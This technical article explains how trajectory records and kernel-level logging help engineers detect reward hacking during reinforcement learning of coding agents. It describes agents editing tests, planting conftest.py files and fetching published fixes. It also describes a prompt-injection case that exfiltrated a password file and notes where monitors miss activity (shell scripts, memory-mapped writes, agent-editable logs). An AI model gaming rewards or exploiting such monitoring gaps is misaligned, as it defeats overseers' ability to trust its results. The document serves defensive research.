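# Trajectory-level observability for reinforcement learning of LLM agents

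## How language-model agents are trained by reinforcement and what a trajectory record adds

Trajectory-level observability is the practice of recording what a language-model agent does during each attempt at a training task, in enough detail that engineers can judge its behaviour as well as the result. A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools. The model writes text, software executes any commands in that text, and the output returns to the model as input. Under reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On programming tasks, the reward usually depends only on the end result, typically whether a set of tests passes. A trajectory record adds a structured account of the commands in each attempt, the programs they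 started, the files the agent read and changed, and the network connections it opened, so that engineers can check the reward against this evidence.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, use "trajectory-level observability" to mean linking training curves to evidence from individual attempts, chiefly so that researchers can find out why a run went wrong. The term is not established, and closely related work uses other names. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes a trajectory-level behaviour monitor, and *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes a typed event record called a trajectory data protocol. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, treat observability as one dimension in the design of a harness, the software that passes the model's tool calls to the environment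 and returns the results. Support for observability in training software is still patchy. Du and colleagues compared eleven training frameworks and credited two, including their own, with full support for monitoring runs and diagnosing failures, and two more with partial support. They list no reported support for the other seven.

### One training step on a coding task

*SANDMAN* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as Amazon runs it. Each task supplies an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature), a code repository fixed at a particular commit, a container image with the software the project needs, and tests. The trainer uses the image to start a sandbox, an isolated container in which the agent can run commands and edit files. Over many turns, the agent searches the repository, opens files, changes them, perhaps runs some tests, and eventually stops. Each run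 is called a rollout, and its trajectory is the ordered sequence of what the agent generated, did and observed.

The trainer then extracts a patch, the difference between the agent's files and the original commit, and applies it in a second sandbox built from the same image, where the tests run. The test result becomes the reward, which the learner uses to update the policy (the model in its current state, viewed as a rule for choosing what to write next). The trainer releases both sandboxes, and any low-level evidence not yet copied out is lost.

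A great deal of behaviour goes into that one verdict. In Du and colleagues' run with a harness called OpenHands, a trial took about 15 minutes on average, and by the end of training a trajectory averaged 83 turns and roughly 91,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. The reward for all of it was a 0 or a 1. In their notation,

r(x, τ) = V(s_final),

where x is the task, τ the trajectory, V the task's verifier and s_final the state of the repository after the last turn. The trajectory stands on the left of the equation, but the right-hand side depends only on the final state. Two trajectories that end in the same state therefore earn the same reward, however differently they got there.

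### Reward hacking, and why a passing score cannot expose it

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) gives a simple example of an agent whose code fails a test. The agent can pass by repairing the code or by deleting the test. It can also edit the test. Suppose a date function fails one test because it returns the wrong answer for leap years. An honest agent corrects the function, while another agent changes the test to expect the wrong answer. If the grader runs the tests as the agent left them, both rollouts earn 1, because the score only reflects whether the code and the tests agree.

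Engineers can close this route by changing the grader. An earlier agent at Amazon had bypassed the tests with a conftest.py, a configuration file that the Python test runner loads automatically. Yan and colleagues' trainer now leaves test-configuration files out of the patch and restores the official tests before grading. Changing the grader in this way does not stop every shortcut. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a Xiaomi model, describes solution leakage, in which the agent obtains the published fix for the bug and bases its patch on it. The patch may be identical to one written without the published fix. A reviewer then cannot detect the leak from the patch or the score, and has to look in the trajectory for the command that fetched the file or the network connection that carried it.

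This behaviour is not rare. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues measured test-file editing at rates of 2.4 to 19.4%, reading of the repository's version history (which can contain the later fix) at 4.6 to 20.5%, and downloading of the reference fix at 1.9%. The Qwen Team found test tampering in 3.69% of one model's rollouts, in environments it had already hardened. Those rollouts passed 47.3% of the time, compared with an average of 60.0%. Rollouts that retrieved a solution artefact, 4.32% of the total, passed 72.3% of the time. These are only associations, and the tasks where agents look for a published fix may differ from the rest. Still, they fit the view that hardening had stopped agents from gaining reward by tampering with tests, but not by retrieving solutions.

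Researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses a definition based on the agent's actions and fixed before the analysis, so a run that modifies the test files counts as reward hacking even if its solution is correct. *FrogNano* (2026) labels a hack "present" if the agent attempted it and "effective" if the attempt could plausibly have changed the reward. Readers comparing rates across papers need to know which definition each rate is based on.

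The average reward over a whole run doesn't show whether agents have learned the task, because it also rises when they learn a shortcut. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training agents with reinforcement learning, therefore recommends logging every full trajectory with its score. *HarnessX* (2026) reports the same difficulty in automatically revising harnesses rather than models. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, scores could rise through genuine retrieval or through exploiting the answer format, and only inspecting how the improvement came about could separate the two.

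### How the update reinforces a shortcut

Amazon's loop turns rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that works by comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, samples a group of outputs for the same question and gives output i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward of that output and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token of the output receives the same advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the quantity is entirely relative: it measures an output against its peers from the same prompt. For agents, as Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, set out, the advantages in a group normally sum to zero, and the update makes trajectories above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely.

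An example group has eight rollouts on the leap-year bug, the same group size that Du and colleagues use. Two rollouts fix the function and pass, three edit the test and pass, and three try to fix the function without editing the test and fail. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484.

| Kind of rollout | Number | Reward | Advantage |
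|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 2 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Pass by shortcut | 3 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Honest failure | 3 | 0 | −1.29 |

(These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Dividing by seven gives +0.72 and −1.21 and leaves the argument as it is.)

The update reinforces each shortcut as strongly as each honest pass. Because there are three shortcuts and two honest passes, 60% of the group's positive advantage goes to test editing. The update also makes the approach taken in the three honest failures less likely, even though those rollouts addressed the actual bug.

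The problem is worse on harder tasks. Suppose seven rollouts fail without cheating and one passes by editing the test. The mean reward falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331, so the rollout that edited the test gets an advantage of +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. Because the formula gives the largest advantages to the rarest passes, it rewards a shortcut most on tasks the agent cannot otherwise solve.

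If all eight rollouts take the shortcut, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes no gradient, so the outcome reward doesn't push the policy back towards solving the task as intended. Groups with equal rewards are a normal part of training. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, their share grew from 44.7% in the first epoch to 51.4% in the last because more groups passed on all eight attempts. When a group passes every attempt, the rewards alone don't show whether it solved the task as intended or took the shortcut.

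Because the actions in a trajectory share one advantage, an update can reinforce a hack that did not affect the score. Suppose an agent edits a test, the grader restores the original, and the agent's real fix passes. The edit then receives the same positive advantage as the fix, even though it is, in *FrogNano*'s terms, present but not effective. A better grader therefore protects the score from such hacks but does not necessarily discourage them.

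### What the record adds

*AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation framework, defines a trajectory as an ordered sequence of user queries, tool calls, tool results and agent replies, with system-level observations such as process events, file modifications and network interactions attached to each tool call. This definition also suits training. The system-level observations matter because a tool call contains only what the agent asked for. A single call to a build script may start a dozen programs, rewrite files and open connections, and the text returned to the model may mention none of this. For the eight rollouts above, a complete record would show that three of the five passing runs wrote to the test file and the other two did not.

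*BenchShield* (2026) tested how well a language model could identify reward hacking without the lower-level events. The model received the task description, the agent-facing transcript and the outcome for each of 40 trajectories. Its accuracy was 36.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Taking the majority over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The sample is small, so the exact accuracy deserves little weight. The model did poorly because the transcript shows what the agent attempted, but a reader also needs the grader's source code to establish which attempts could affect the result, and a record of the outcome to establish whether one did.

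The trajectory record also helps when legitimate work scores zero. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches, the known fixes for their tasks, under several execution conditions. The verdict changed with the conditions for 15 patches, and for 11 of these, blocking outbound network traffic was one of the conditions that changed it. Du and colleagues report a run in which validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of the 172 trajectories had reached the verifier, and the records of how each trajectory ended led the researchers to a fault in the task setup. From the reward curve alone, the policy appeared to have deteriorated.

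A stored record also lets engineers revise rewards after a rollout has finished. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging each component of the reward with the version of the code that computed it, so that a team can re-score old rollouts without running them again. The protocol in *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* would allow later corrections to an event's reward without changing the original record of events.

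A trajectory record does not prevent reward hacking by itself, since someone still has to decide what to do with it. *HarnessX* describes structured traces as necessary for detecting such problems but insufficient for preventing them. It reports that on one benchmark, small regressions accumulated below the detection threshold despite five rounds of earlier traces.

### Four uses, and the contrast with automatic selection

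Engineers use trajectory records in four ways. First, a record can be the input to a reward model, a second model that scores behaviour. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) supplies pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories for training reward models that judge entire multi-turn runs. Second, a record can trigger a penalty. The Qwen Team logs commands, network accesses, git operations and opened or edited files, and reduces the reward when a rollout matches a high-risk pattern. Third, records can be used to filter the training data. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a database design for such records, lists applications that include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model trains only on successful trajectories. Fourth, people can read the records. Du and colleagues make human review the last of the five stages in their workflow, but Amazon's runs created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks,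 and at that scale reviewers could read only a small sample.

Automatic selection here means the narrower case in which the trainer keeps or reinforces trajectories based only on a score computed from the record. It differs from the four uses in degree, since a filter with a threshold also runs automatically, but in those uses engineers combine the record with a check of the outcome, a threshold validated on labelled cases, and human review. The *BenchShield* experiment shows the risk of relying on the record alone. A trainer that kept whatever that transcript judge approved would have discarded five in eight legitimate runs and kept about two in three hacks.

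*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining tests with a model-based judge. A patch must first pass the tests in a separate environment. The judge then examines the submitted code and the verifier for evidence of reward hacking, and a submission it classifies as a successful hack earns zero. Because the judge reviews only patches that passed, its mistakes can deny credit to a legitimate patch or let a hack through, but they cannot give credit to a patch that failed the tests.

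*Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system for generating office-style tasks and training data, is closer to automatic selection. A validity filter keeps only trajectories that offer reliable supervision, which can include ones with tool errors if the agent recovers and reaches a verified outcome. A second stage ranks the remaining trajectories, within bins of similar length, by their estimated value to the particular model that will learn from them. This ranking would be automatic selection if used alone, but here it applies only to trajectories that have passed the filter.

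## What to record, where to capture it and how to check that it is complete

Engineers can collect evidence about a rollout from the harness, the operating system, and the files that remain at the end. Each misses some evidence that another can capture, so a useful record combines all three.

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model requests and replies, tool calls, the text that tools return | What a command does once it has started |
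| Operating system | Process starts, file reads and writes, network connections | The model's text, and so the apparent reason for a command |
| Final state | Differences between the files before and after the rollout | File reads, connections, temporary files, the order of events |

### Why one shell call can hide most of a rollout

Suppose an agent working on the leap-year bug makes a single tool call, `bash check.sh`. The harness passes the command to a shell. The script edits the test file, tries to download something and runs the tests, and then the harness returns the printed text, "12 passed", to the model. The harness records none of the script's steps, because the script and the programs it starts access files and the network directly through the operating system.

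A reader can sometimes recover the missing steps from the transcript. If the agent wrote `check.sh` with a file-editing tool, the script's text appears earlier in the transcript. But if the script came with the repository or was generated by another program, its text may never have been in the transcript. For this reason, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls application-level tracing easy to bypass with a single shell command.

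The final file differences, which a trainer needs anyway to extract the patch, would reveal the edited test, whichever program made the edit. They don't show what the agent read or any change it undid before the end, such as when the script edits the test, runs it and then restores the original. If the comparison covers only the repository, it also misses changes to installed packages and system files.

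### Logging in and around the harness

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's software for running agents in training and evaluation environments, collects much of its evidence at the model server, which receives the harness's requests and returns the model's replies. According to NVIDIA's *Model-Call Capture*, the server can record requests, responses, token counts, reasoning, delays and errors, as well as the tool calls in a reply and any tool results the harness sends in the next request. It does not capture the tools running, events in the environment, or the structure of any subagents (agents that the main agent starts to handle part of the task).

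The server identifies a request's rollout from a prefix in the URL. If a custom agent omits the prefix, the server responds as usual but doesn't record the call. It also doesn't record calls the agent sends directly to an outside model provider. In both cases the agent works normally, so nobody will notice the missing calls unless they look for them.

Other tools record from inside the agent's own program. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, wrap the public methods of an agent written in Python. When the agent calls a method, the wrapper logs a start event with a summary of the arguments, runs the original method, and logs either a completion event with the duration and result or an error event. The system sorts its events into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds the method calls. The cognitive surface holds prompts, replies and any reasoning the software can extract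 from them, and the contextual surface holds web requests, database queries and similar exchanges. Every event has the same outer fields, including a unique identifier, a timestamp, and identifiers for its trace and span. (A span is one timed unit of work, and a trace is a tree of spans.)

AgentTrace can export its events to OpenTelemetry, an open tracing standard whose main benefit is that different analysis tools can read the same trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool. As of April 2026, the conventions had "Development" status, so field names may change. They also make message content optional, so a system with default settings can produce a valid trace that contains none of the conversation. AgentTrace records more of the model's text and gives it a fixed place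 in the schema.

Neither approach solves the problem of the shell script. AgentTrace captures web requests by modifying common Python libraries inside the agent's process, so it misses requests made by a separate program such as `curl`. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements.

Standard telemetry and trajectory records also serve different purposes. NeMo Gym can produce one OpenTelemetry trace per rollout across its servers, which NVIDIA describes as a way to find out where time goes and what failed. NVIDIA's *Observability* lists these traces separately from "rollout evidence", the saved model calls and agent activity, and engineers have to turn on each one. A team that has turned on only telemetry may be able to see in detail which servers are slow but have very little record of what its agents did.

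### Recording system events with eBPF

A program normally has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or make a connection, whether it is a shell script, a compiler or a downloaded binary. Recording requests to the kernel therefore covers programs that nobody thought to instrument.

On Linux, the usual method is eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which runs small programs inside the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. An engineer attaches a program to a hook, such as the point where a process starts, and the kernel runs the program whenever that event occurs. Before the program is loaded, the kernel's verifier analyses it and rejects it if it cannot establish properties such as bounded control flow and the validity of every memory access. The program can keep information between events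 in tables called maps. It sends event records through a buffer to software outside the kernel, which assembles them. The verifier protects the kernel from a faulty monitoring program, but it does not check that the program records the right events.

AgentSight uses eBPF to collect the model's text and system events together. One probe attaches to the library functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, so it can copy the agent's exchanges with the model unencrypted. Other probes record program starts, file opens and connections. A filter in the kernel tracks the processes descended from the agent and discards events from unrelated programs.

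The collector then links each model reply to the system events that followed it. It uses process ancestry, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and matches between the text of the reply and the arguments of system calls, such as a shared filename or web address. Zheng and colleagues tested this on an agent asked to clone and build a C project. The project's README led the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, which it followed, sending the system's password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the first page fetch to the final transmission, and merged them into 37. A second language model classified this trace as an attack with high confidence.

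Zheng and colleagues write that these signals "definitively establish" causal links, but they do not report how often the links are correct. The time window is the weakest signal. A build may run for minutes after the reply that started it, and two agents working at once can produce events in the same half-second. Process ancestry is more reliable, and during training it may be enough. The trainer usually runs the model itself, so it already has the text and doesn't need to intercept encrypted traffic. It still has to link each tool call to the processes that call started.

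Ancestry fails when influence passes through a file to a process that the agent did not start. Agent-Warden addresses this case by giving each process and file a mark that records whether the agent may have influenced it. A new process inherits its parent's mark. When a marked process writes to a file, the file becomes marked, and when an unmarked process reads a marked file, so does the process. When a marked child process ends, its parent also receives the mark. Cui and colleagues write the update as

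τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)),

where τ is a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each process and file, and C has a single 1 showing which entity the current event lets influence which other. The symbol ⊗ stands for Boolean matrix multiplication and ∨ for "or", so a mark can spread but never disappears. The software does not actually multiply matrices. It updates the two entities involved in each event.

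In the main test, the agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it with the `mv` command. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, later launched a program that read the renamed file. Langfuse, a widely used application-level tracing tool, recorded the events inside the agent's program but could not connect the later read to them. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain. It could follow the file through the rename because it attaches the mark to the inode, the kernel's record of a file, which stays the same when the name changes. The result held in all 30 runs for each combination of two software versions and two processor types. Because the workload was designed to produce a known chain, the test shows that the rules work as intended but does not measure how much of an unscripted agent's activity Agent-Warden would capture.

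A similar chain occurs in training when the grader runs in the agent's sandbox. The agent writes a `conftest.py`, and the trainer later starts a test runner that loads it. Process ancestry would not connect the test runner to the process that wrote the file, but the mark on the file would. If the trainer copies the patch into a second sandbox, as Amazon's does, the mark is not copied with it, and the trainer has to connect the two processes through the patch.

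Cui and colleagues state that Agent-Warden does not capture memory-mapped file access, in which a program changes a file by writing to memory, or operations submitted through `io_uring`, a Linux interface for batching file operations. It also does not track network endpoints, so a trainer that relied on it would need another source for connections, such as the log of a proxy that handles the sandbox's outbound traffic. NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions made* (2026) describes such a log for its OpenShell software. Each entry gives the destination host and port, the program that tried to connect, and whether the proxy allowed it. This is a vendor's description of its own product, with no independent test.

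The reported slowdown from kernel recording is small. AgentSight slowed three tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%. That average is only a rough guide, because each condition was run only three times and the largest slowdown was about one second on a 23-second task. Agent-Warden's measurements are more reliable. Over 90 rounds of a synthetic workload of process starts, file operations and renames, it added 0.2 to 1.1% to the running time on a desktop processor and 3.5% on a smaller ARM processor. Neither study measured the slowdown on a machine running many training sandboxes at once.

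### A minimal event record

A shared schema combines the different sources into one record. To be useful, it needs at least an identifier for each event and the following fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rollout | Which attempt the event belongs to, including a retry number |
| Parent event | The event that led to this one |
| Process | The process responsible, identified by its number and start time |
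| Time | When the event began, on a clock common to all sources |
| Type | Model call, tool call, process start, file read, file write, connection, file difference |
| Target | The command, file or address |
| Result | Success, failure, exit status or returned text |
| Capture gap | Anything known to be missing, or "unknown" if the collector can't tell |

The process field needs a start time because Linux reuses process IDs. The retry number distinguishes a failed attempt from its replacement. NeMo Gym adds a suffix to the rollout's identifier for the same purpose. Trainers also store the reward and its components with the record.

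The invented record below shows the events during the call to `bash check.sh`, all from attempt 0 of rollout leap-5. Times are in seconds from the model call. The table omits process start times to save space.

| Event | Parent | Process | Time | Type | Target | Result | Capture gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | harness | 0.00 | model call | policy | requests `bash check.sh` | none |
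| 2 | 1 | harness | 1.90 | tool call | `bash check.sh` | returns "12 passed" | none |
| 3 | 2 | 410 | 1.93 | process start | `bash check.sh` | exit 0 | none |
| 4 | 3 | 411 | 1.97 | process start | `python fix.py` | exit 0 | none |
| 5 | 4 | 411 | 2.08 | file read | `src/dates.py` | success | none |
| 6 | 4 | 411 | 2.11 | file write | `tests/test_dates.py` | success | content not recorded |
| 7 | 3 | 412 | 2.20 | process start | `curl` | exit 7 | none |
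| 8 | 7 | 412 | 2.22 | connection | 203.0.113.7, port 443 | denied | none |
| 9 | 3 | 413 | 2.41 | process start | `pytest` | exit 0 | none |
| 10 | 9 | 413 | 2.86 | file read | `tests/test_dates.py` | success | none |
| 11 | – | trainer | 95.20 | file difference | `tests/test_dates.py` | one line changed | repository only |

The harness could supply only events 1 and 2. Events 3 to 10 come from the kernel and the network proxy, and event 11 comes from the trainer's comparison of the files. A reader can follow the parent column from event 6 to trace the edited test back to `fix.py`, then to `check.sh`, and finally to the model call that requested it. The record also shows that the test run in event 9 used the edited file. The kernel probe did not save what `fix.py` wrote, but the file comparison shows the changed line.

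The link between events 2 and 3 joins the harness log to the kernel log. The harness can make this link exact by recording the ID of the process it starts. Otherwise, the collector has to infer the link from times and arguments, as AgentSight does, and should mark it as inferred. The collector should also record each process's parent when the process starts, because a script can launch a background process and exit, and Linux then assigns the background process a new parent. A collector that looks up the parent afterwards would lose the connection to the tool call.

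### Checking that the record is complete

If event 6 were missing, the record would look like that of a rollout that only ran the tests, and a detector searching it for writes to test files would find none. A kernel probe can lose events when they arrive faster than the collector reads them. An absent event is therefore evidence that nothing happened only if the collector covered that channel and was working throughout. Individual values can also be missing. In NeMo Gym's model-call records, a null token count means the number is unknown, for instance because the provider didn't report it, so a program that reads null as zero will compute the wrong total.

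A collector can reveal some lost records by registering an action before it happens. NeMo Gym's model server writes a "claim" to a file before it forwards a request and removes the claim once it has saved the record. If a record has not arrived when the trainer assembles the rollout, the trainer adds a code to the rollout's list of gaps. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* specifies a running sequence number for tool events that a harness sends to Dynamo, NVIDIA's model-serving software, so a jump in the numbers indicates a lost event.

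These precautions matter because recording software usually lets the agent keep running when recording fails. AgentTrace never blocks execution after a logging error, and NVIDIA's software logs capture failures without failing the model request. This is sensible for a service with customers, but in training it can produce a rollout with a valid reward and an incomplete record. The trainer needs a rule for such rollouts. NVIDIA's training software masks any rollout whose training tokens were not fully captured, which excludes it from the update.

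Comparing sources can reveal missing events that can't be detected from one source alone. If the final file comparison shows a changed file and the kernel log contains no write to it, the log is incomplete. This check would catch a memory-mapped write that Agent-Warden missed, if the change was still present at the final comparison. A tool call with no matching process start may also mean that an event is missing, unless the harness handles that tool within its own process. A trainer can test the whole logging path by running a known command in each sandbox before the agent starts and checking that the expected events arrive.

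A subagent has its own conversation with the model, so its calls look like a separate rollout unless the harness records the connection. Dynamo provides a field for the parent trajectory, but it is optional, and leaving it empty causes no error.

When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, many harnesses compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. The model then acts on the summary, but a simple log may still show the full conversation, so a reviewer could conclude that the model ignored an instruction that was missing from the summary. The record therefore needs to include the original messages, the summary, the call that produced it and the point where it took effect.

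A model server can detect compaction only indirectly. In one mode, NeMo Gym compares each request with the conversation history it has already captured. If they do not match, it starts a new chain of calls and stores a reason, such as "no prefix match". NVIDIA describes these reasons as diagnostic observations, not proof that the harness compacted anything.

**Infrastructure failures.** A sandbox crash and a wrong answer can both produce a reward of 0. If the trainer treats the crash as an ordinary failure, the update discourages whatever the agent was doing when the sandbox crashed. The record therefore has to show whether the verifier finished and, if not, what went wrong. In NeMo Gym, one field records whether the evaluation finished and another excludes the reward from the scores. If the evaluation is incomplete or the reward is excluded, two more fields must give the kind of failure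 and the reason.

An agent can keep running after the trainer has abandoned its rollout, so the record needs a definite end. NeMo Gym rejects new model calls from the rollout, waits for calls in progress to finish and then closes the record. It leaves a marker file so that a late call cannot start a new record under the same name. Background processes in the sandbox also need to finish or be stopped before the trainer compares files. If one is still writing during the comparison, the record and the final state may disagree.

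**Keeping the log out of the agent's reach.** An agent with a shell can change any file its user account can change. If the harness runs in the sandbox under the same account and keeps its log there, the agent can edit or delete the log, perhaps by accident while clearing disk space. AgentTrace only appends to its local log, but that would not stop another program from overwriting the file. The log is safer at the model server, at a network proxy or on the host machine. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026) states that OpenShell keeps its connection log in a gateway, where engineers can retrieve it after the session ends.

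Containers share the host's kernel, so an eBPF collector on the host can record events inside a container without installing software in it. A sandbox built as a virtual machine has its own kernel, so the probes must run inside the virtual machine. Both designs depend on the agent not gaining control of the kernel that runs the probes, an assumption that Cui and colleagues state explicitly.

### NeMo Gym's conformance tests

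NVIDIA's *Harness Conformance* reports whether harnesses record the evidence that NeMo Gym expects. Each test is a scripted scenario in which the behaviour of the model, tool and verifier is known in advance. The nine scenarios include a successful tool call, a failed one, a "too many requests" error from the model server, a verifier failure and a context compaction. Some checks confirm that the required fields exist and that references point to the right records. Others compare the saved record with the test's own observations, for example by checking that a tool's saved output matches its real output. Ordinary rollouts have no such independent observations, so these tests can reveal errors that inspecting saved records would miss.

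The results below are from 6 November 2026. P0 is the mandatory tier, and each cell shows the number of scenarios passed out of those measured.

| Harness | P0 | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex, hermes, kilocode, opencode, stirrup | 9/9 | 2/2 | not measured |
| nooa, openclaw, simple | 9/9 | 1/2 | not measured |
| pi | not measured | not measured | not measured |

The three harnesses that scored 1/2 in the P1 tier all failed the compaction scenario. Their records did not show a compaction event, references to the helper calls involved, or later use of the summary. A failed check means only that the evidence was missing or invalid, so we can't tell from it whether the harness compacted the conversation without recording it or never compacted it.

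Several fields had no result for any of the eight harnesses tested. Two of these, the kind of failure and the reason for it, were unmeasured even in the scenario with a failing verifier. NeMo Gym requires them only when an evaluation is incomplete or excluded from the scores, so the scenarios apparently never produced such a case. The tests therefore don't show whether these harnesses label infrastructure failures correctly. The check for the presence of a sandbox record also had no result for any harness, and checks on the sandbox's identity, outcome and errors had results only for opencode and kilocode. All the measurements come from local execution, so they provide little evidence about rollouts spread across many machines.

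The checks behind a perfect score cover model calls, token counts, steps, tool calls, rewards, sandbox records and compaction, but not the processes that a tool call started, the files it touched or the connections it opened. A harness could therefore pass every scenario and still record only events 1 and 2 of the example above. NVIDIA also says that its inspection of saved records does not certify several properties, including the completeness of a finished run and the accuracy of the agent's answers. The inspection checks one designated place for each piece of evidence and does not compare it with copies elsewhere.

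Coverage in NeMo Gym has been changing quickly. On 21 September 2026, NVIDIA's *Trajectory capability matrix* covered 36 agent setups. For 24 of them, the information on individual model calls was complete on the tested path. Only six had complete records of tool output, status and timing, and 28 had none. The codex and kilocode agents were among the 28, yet both passed the mandatory tool checks in November. The results are not directly comparable, because the November checks leave out tool timing. The pi agent had complete tool records in September but no results in November, so an empty cell is best read as unknown.

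NVIDIA's *Rollout Health Checks* look for unreadable records, missing agent activity and inconsistent token counts in finished evaluations. The verifier, not these checks, determines whether the answer is correct. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.token_id_capture.conformance* tests the software that stores and transports the records. If that software is faulty, it can lose records or save ones that another part of the system can't find.

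### Storage costs and secrets

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens, and they regard storing and searching such records in enough detail for debugging as a research problem. At four bytes per token, an average trajectory from Du and colleagues' OpenHands run takes up roughly 0.36 megabytes. But each request to the model normally repeats the conversation so far, so saving every raw request takes about 42 times as much space, or 15 megabytes per rollout, if the conversation grows evenly over its 83 turns. For a million rollouts, that is 15 terabytes instead of 0.36, before compression. Storing each message once and letting later requests refer to it avoids most of this repetition.

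System events are smaller individually but can be very numerous. AgentSight's kernel filter drops events from unrelated processes, and its merging step reduces the volume further. Merging also makes a trace easier to read, but a trainer that keeps only the merged events cannot recover the originals if the merging rule turns out to be wrong.

Sampling is another way to save space. NeMo Gym can record about one rollout in every N, chosen by a calculation on the rollout's identifier, and it can pause recording when the disk is nearly full. It tries to mark rollouts affected by a pause as incomplete, but it does not mark those left out by sampling, so anyone analysing the data later has to know the sampling rule. Sampling is adequate for occasional human review but not for a penalty based on the record. At a rate of one in eight, a group of eight rollouts would have one recorded member on average,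 and the penalty could not be applied to the others.

Complete records can also contain passwords, access keys and private data. AgentSight's probe copies traffic before encryption, including any credentials sent with a request. Dynamo can save selected headers from web requests, but NVIDIA warns that Dynamo does not redact their values, so engineers should not select headers that carry credentials. By default, Dynamo's agent traces store the names and identifiers of tool calls but not the arguments. NVIDIA describes these traces as "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log".

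Leaving out all arguments protects secrets but removes most of the evidence. The example record would show that the agent had used a shell, but not which command it ran. It is better to remove only the secret values, before the record reaches permanent storage, and to mark each removal as a gap. For one benchmark whose records contain images, NeMo Gym uses a gap code to indicate that the software has redacted the history. For credentials, a trainer can replace each value with a keyed hash, a code computed from the value and a private key. A reviewer could then see that an agent read a credential from a file and later sent the same one over the network, without learning what it was.

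## Turning recorded events into judgements about behaviour

The record of the leap-year rollout shows that a script the agent ran wrote to `tests/test_dates.py`. Deciding whether that write was cheating requires a further judgement, because some tasks ask the agent to update the tests. A detector makes this judgement automatically by taking a record and returning a flag or a score. Engineers turn a score into a flag by choosing a threshold. Most detectors are rules, classifiers or model judges.

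### Rules, classifiers and model judges

A rule is an explicit condition on the recorded events. A simple one flags any rollout in which the agent, or a process descended from it, writes to the test directory. In the example record, event 6 triggers this rule. The rule takes almost no compute, and a reviewer can see exactly why it fired. But it can't catch an agent that hard-codes the expected answers in its solution without modifying the tests.

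Rules can also refer to the state of the environment. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a script, `audit.py`, which creates a forbidden directory. A later step deletes the directory, so the final files show no sign of it. The paper's system observes the environment during the run, but only the parts that its rules mention, to reduce overhead. At each step, it determines whether each basic statement in a rule, such as "this directory exists", is true. A model checker, a program that tests logical formulas against sequences of states, then evaluates the whole rule ("this directory never exists"). The system observes the environment before and after tool calls, so if a script made and undid a change within one call, only kernel events would record it.

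A classifier works from numbers computed from the record. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, summarise a web agent's run so far in 31 counts, rates and yes/no indicators, covering things like repeated actions, loops and errors. They then fit a logistic regression,

risk = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the list of features, w and b are weights learned from labelled runs, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Their classifier predicts whether the agent will fail its task, not whether it is cheating, but the same method suits reward hacking. For the leap-year rollout, the features might be one write to a test file, no writes to source files and one denied connection. A classifier can learn that a passing run with this combination is suspicious, even if no single feature is.

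A model judge is a language model that reads the evidence along with instructions on what to look for. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave a judge each problem and the agent's final solution, and asked it to classify the solution as a reward hack, a heuristic that works only on some inputs, or a legitimate attempt. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known hack. This result is limited evidence of accuracy because the 308 submissions contained only 12 confirmed positives, and people reviewed mainly the submissions that some automated method had flagged, so the count would not include a hack that every method missed.

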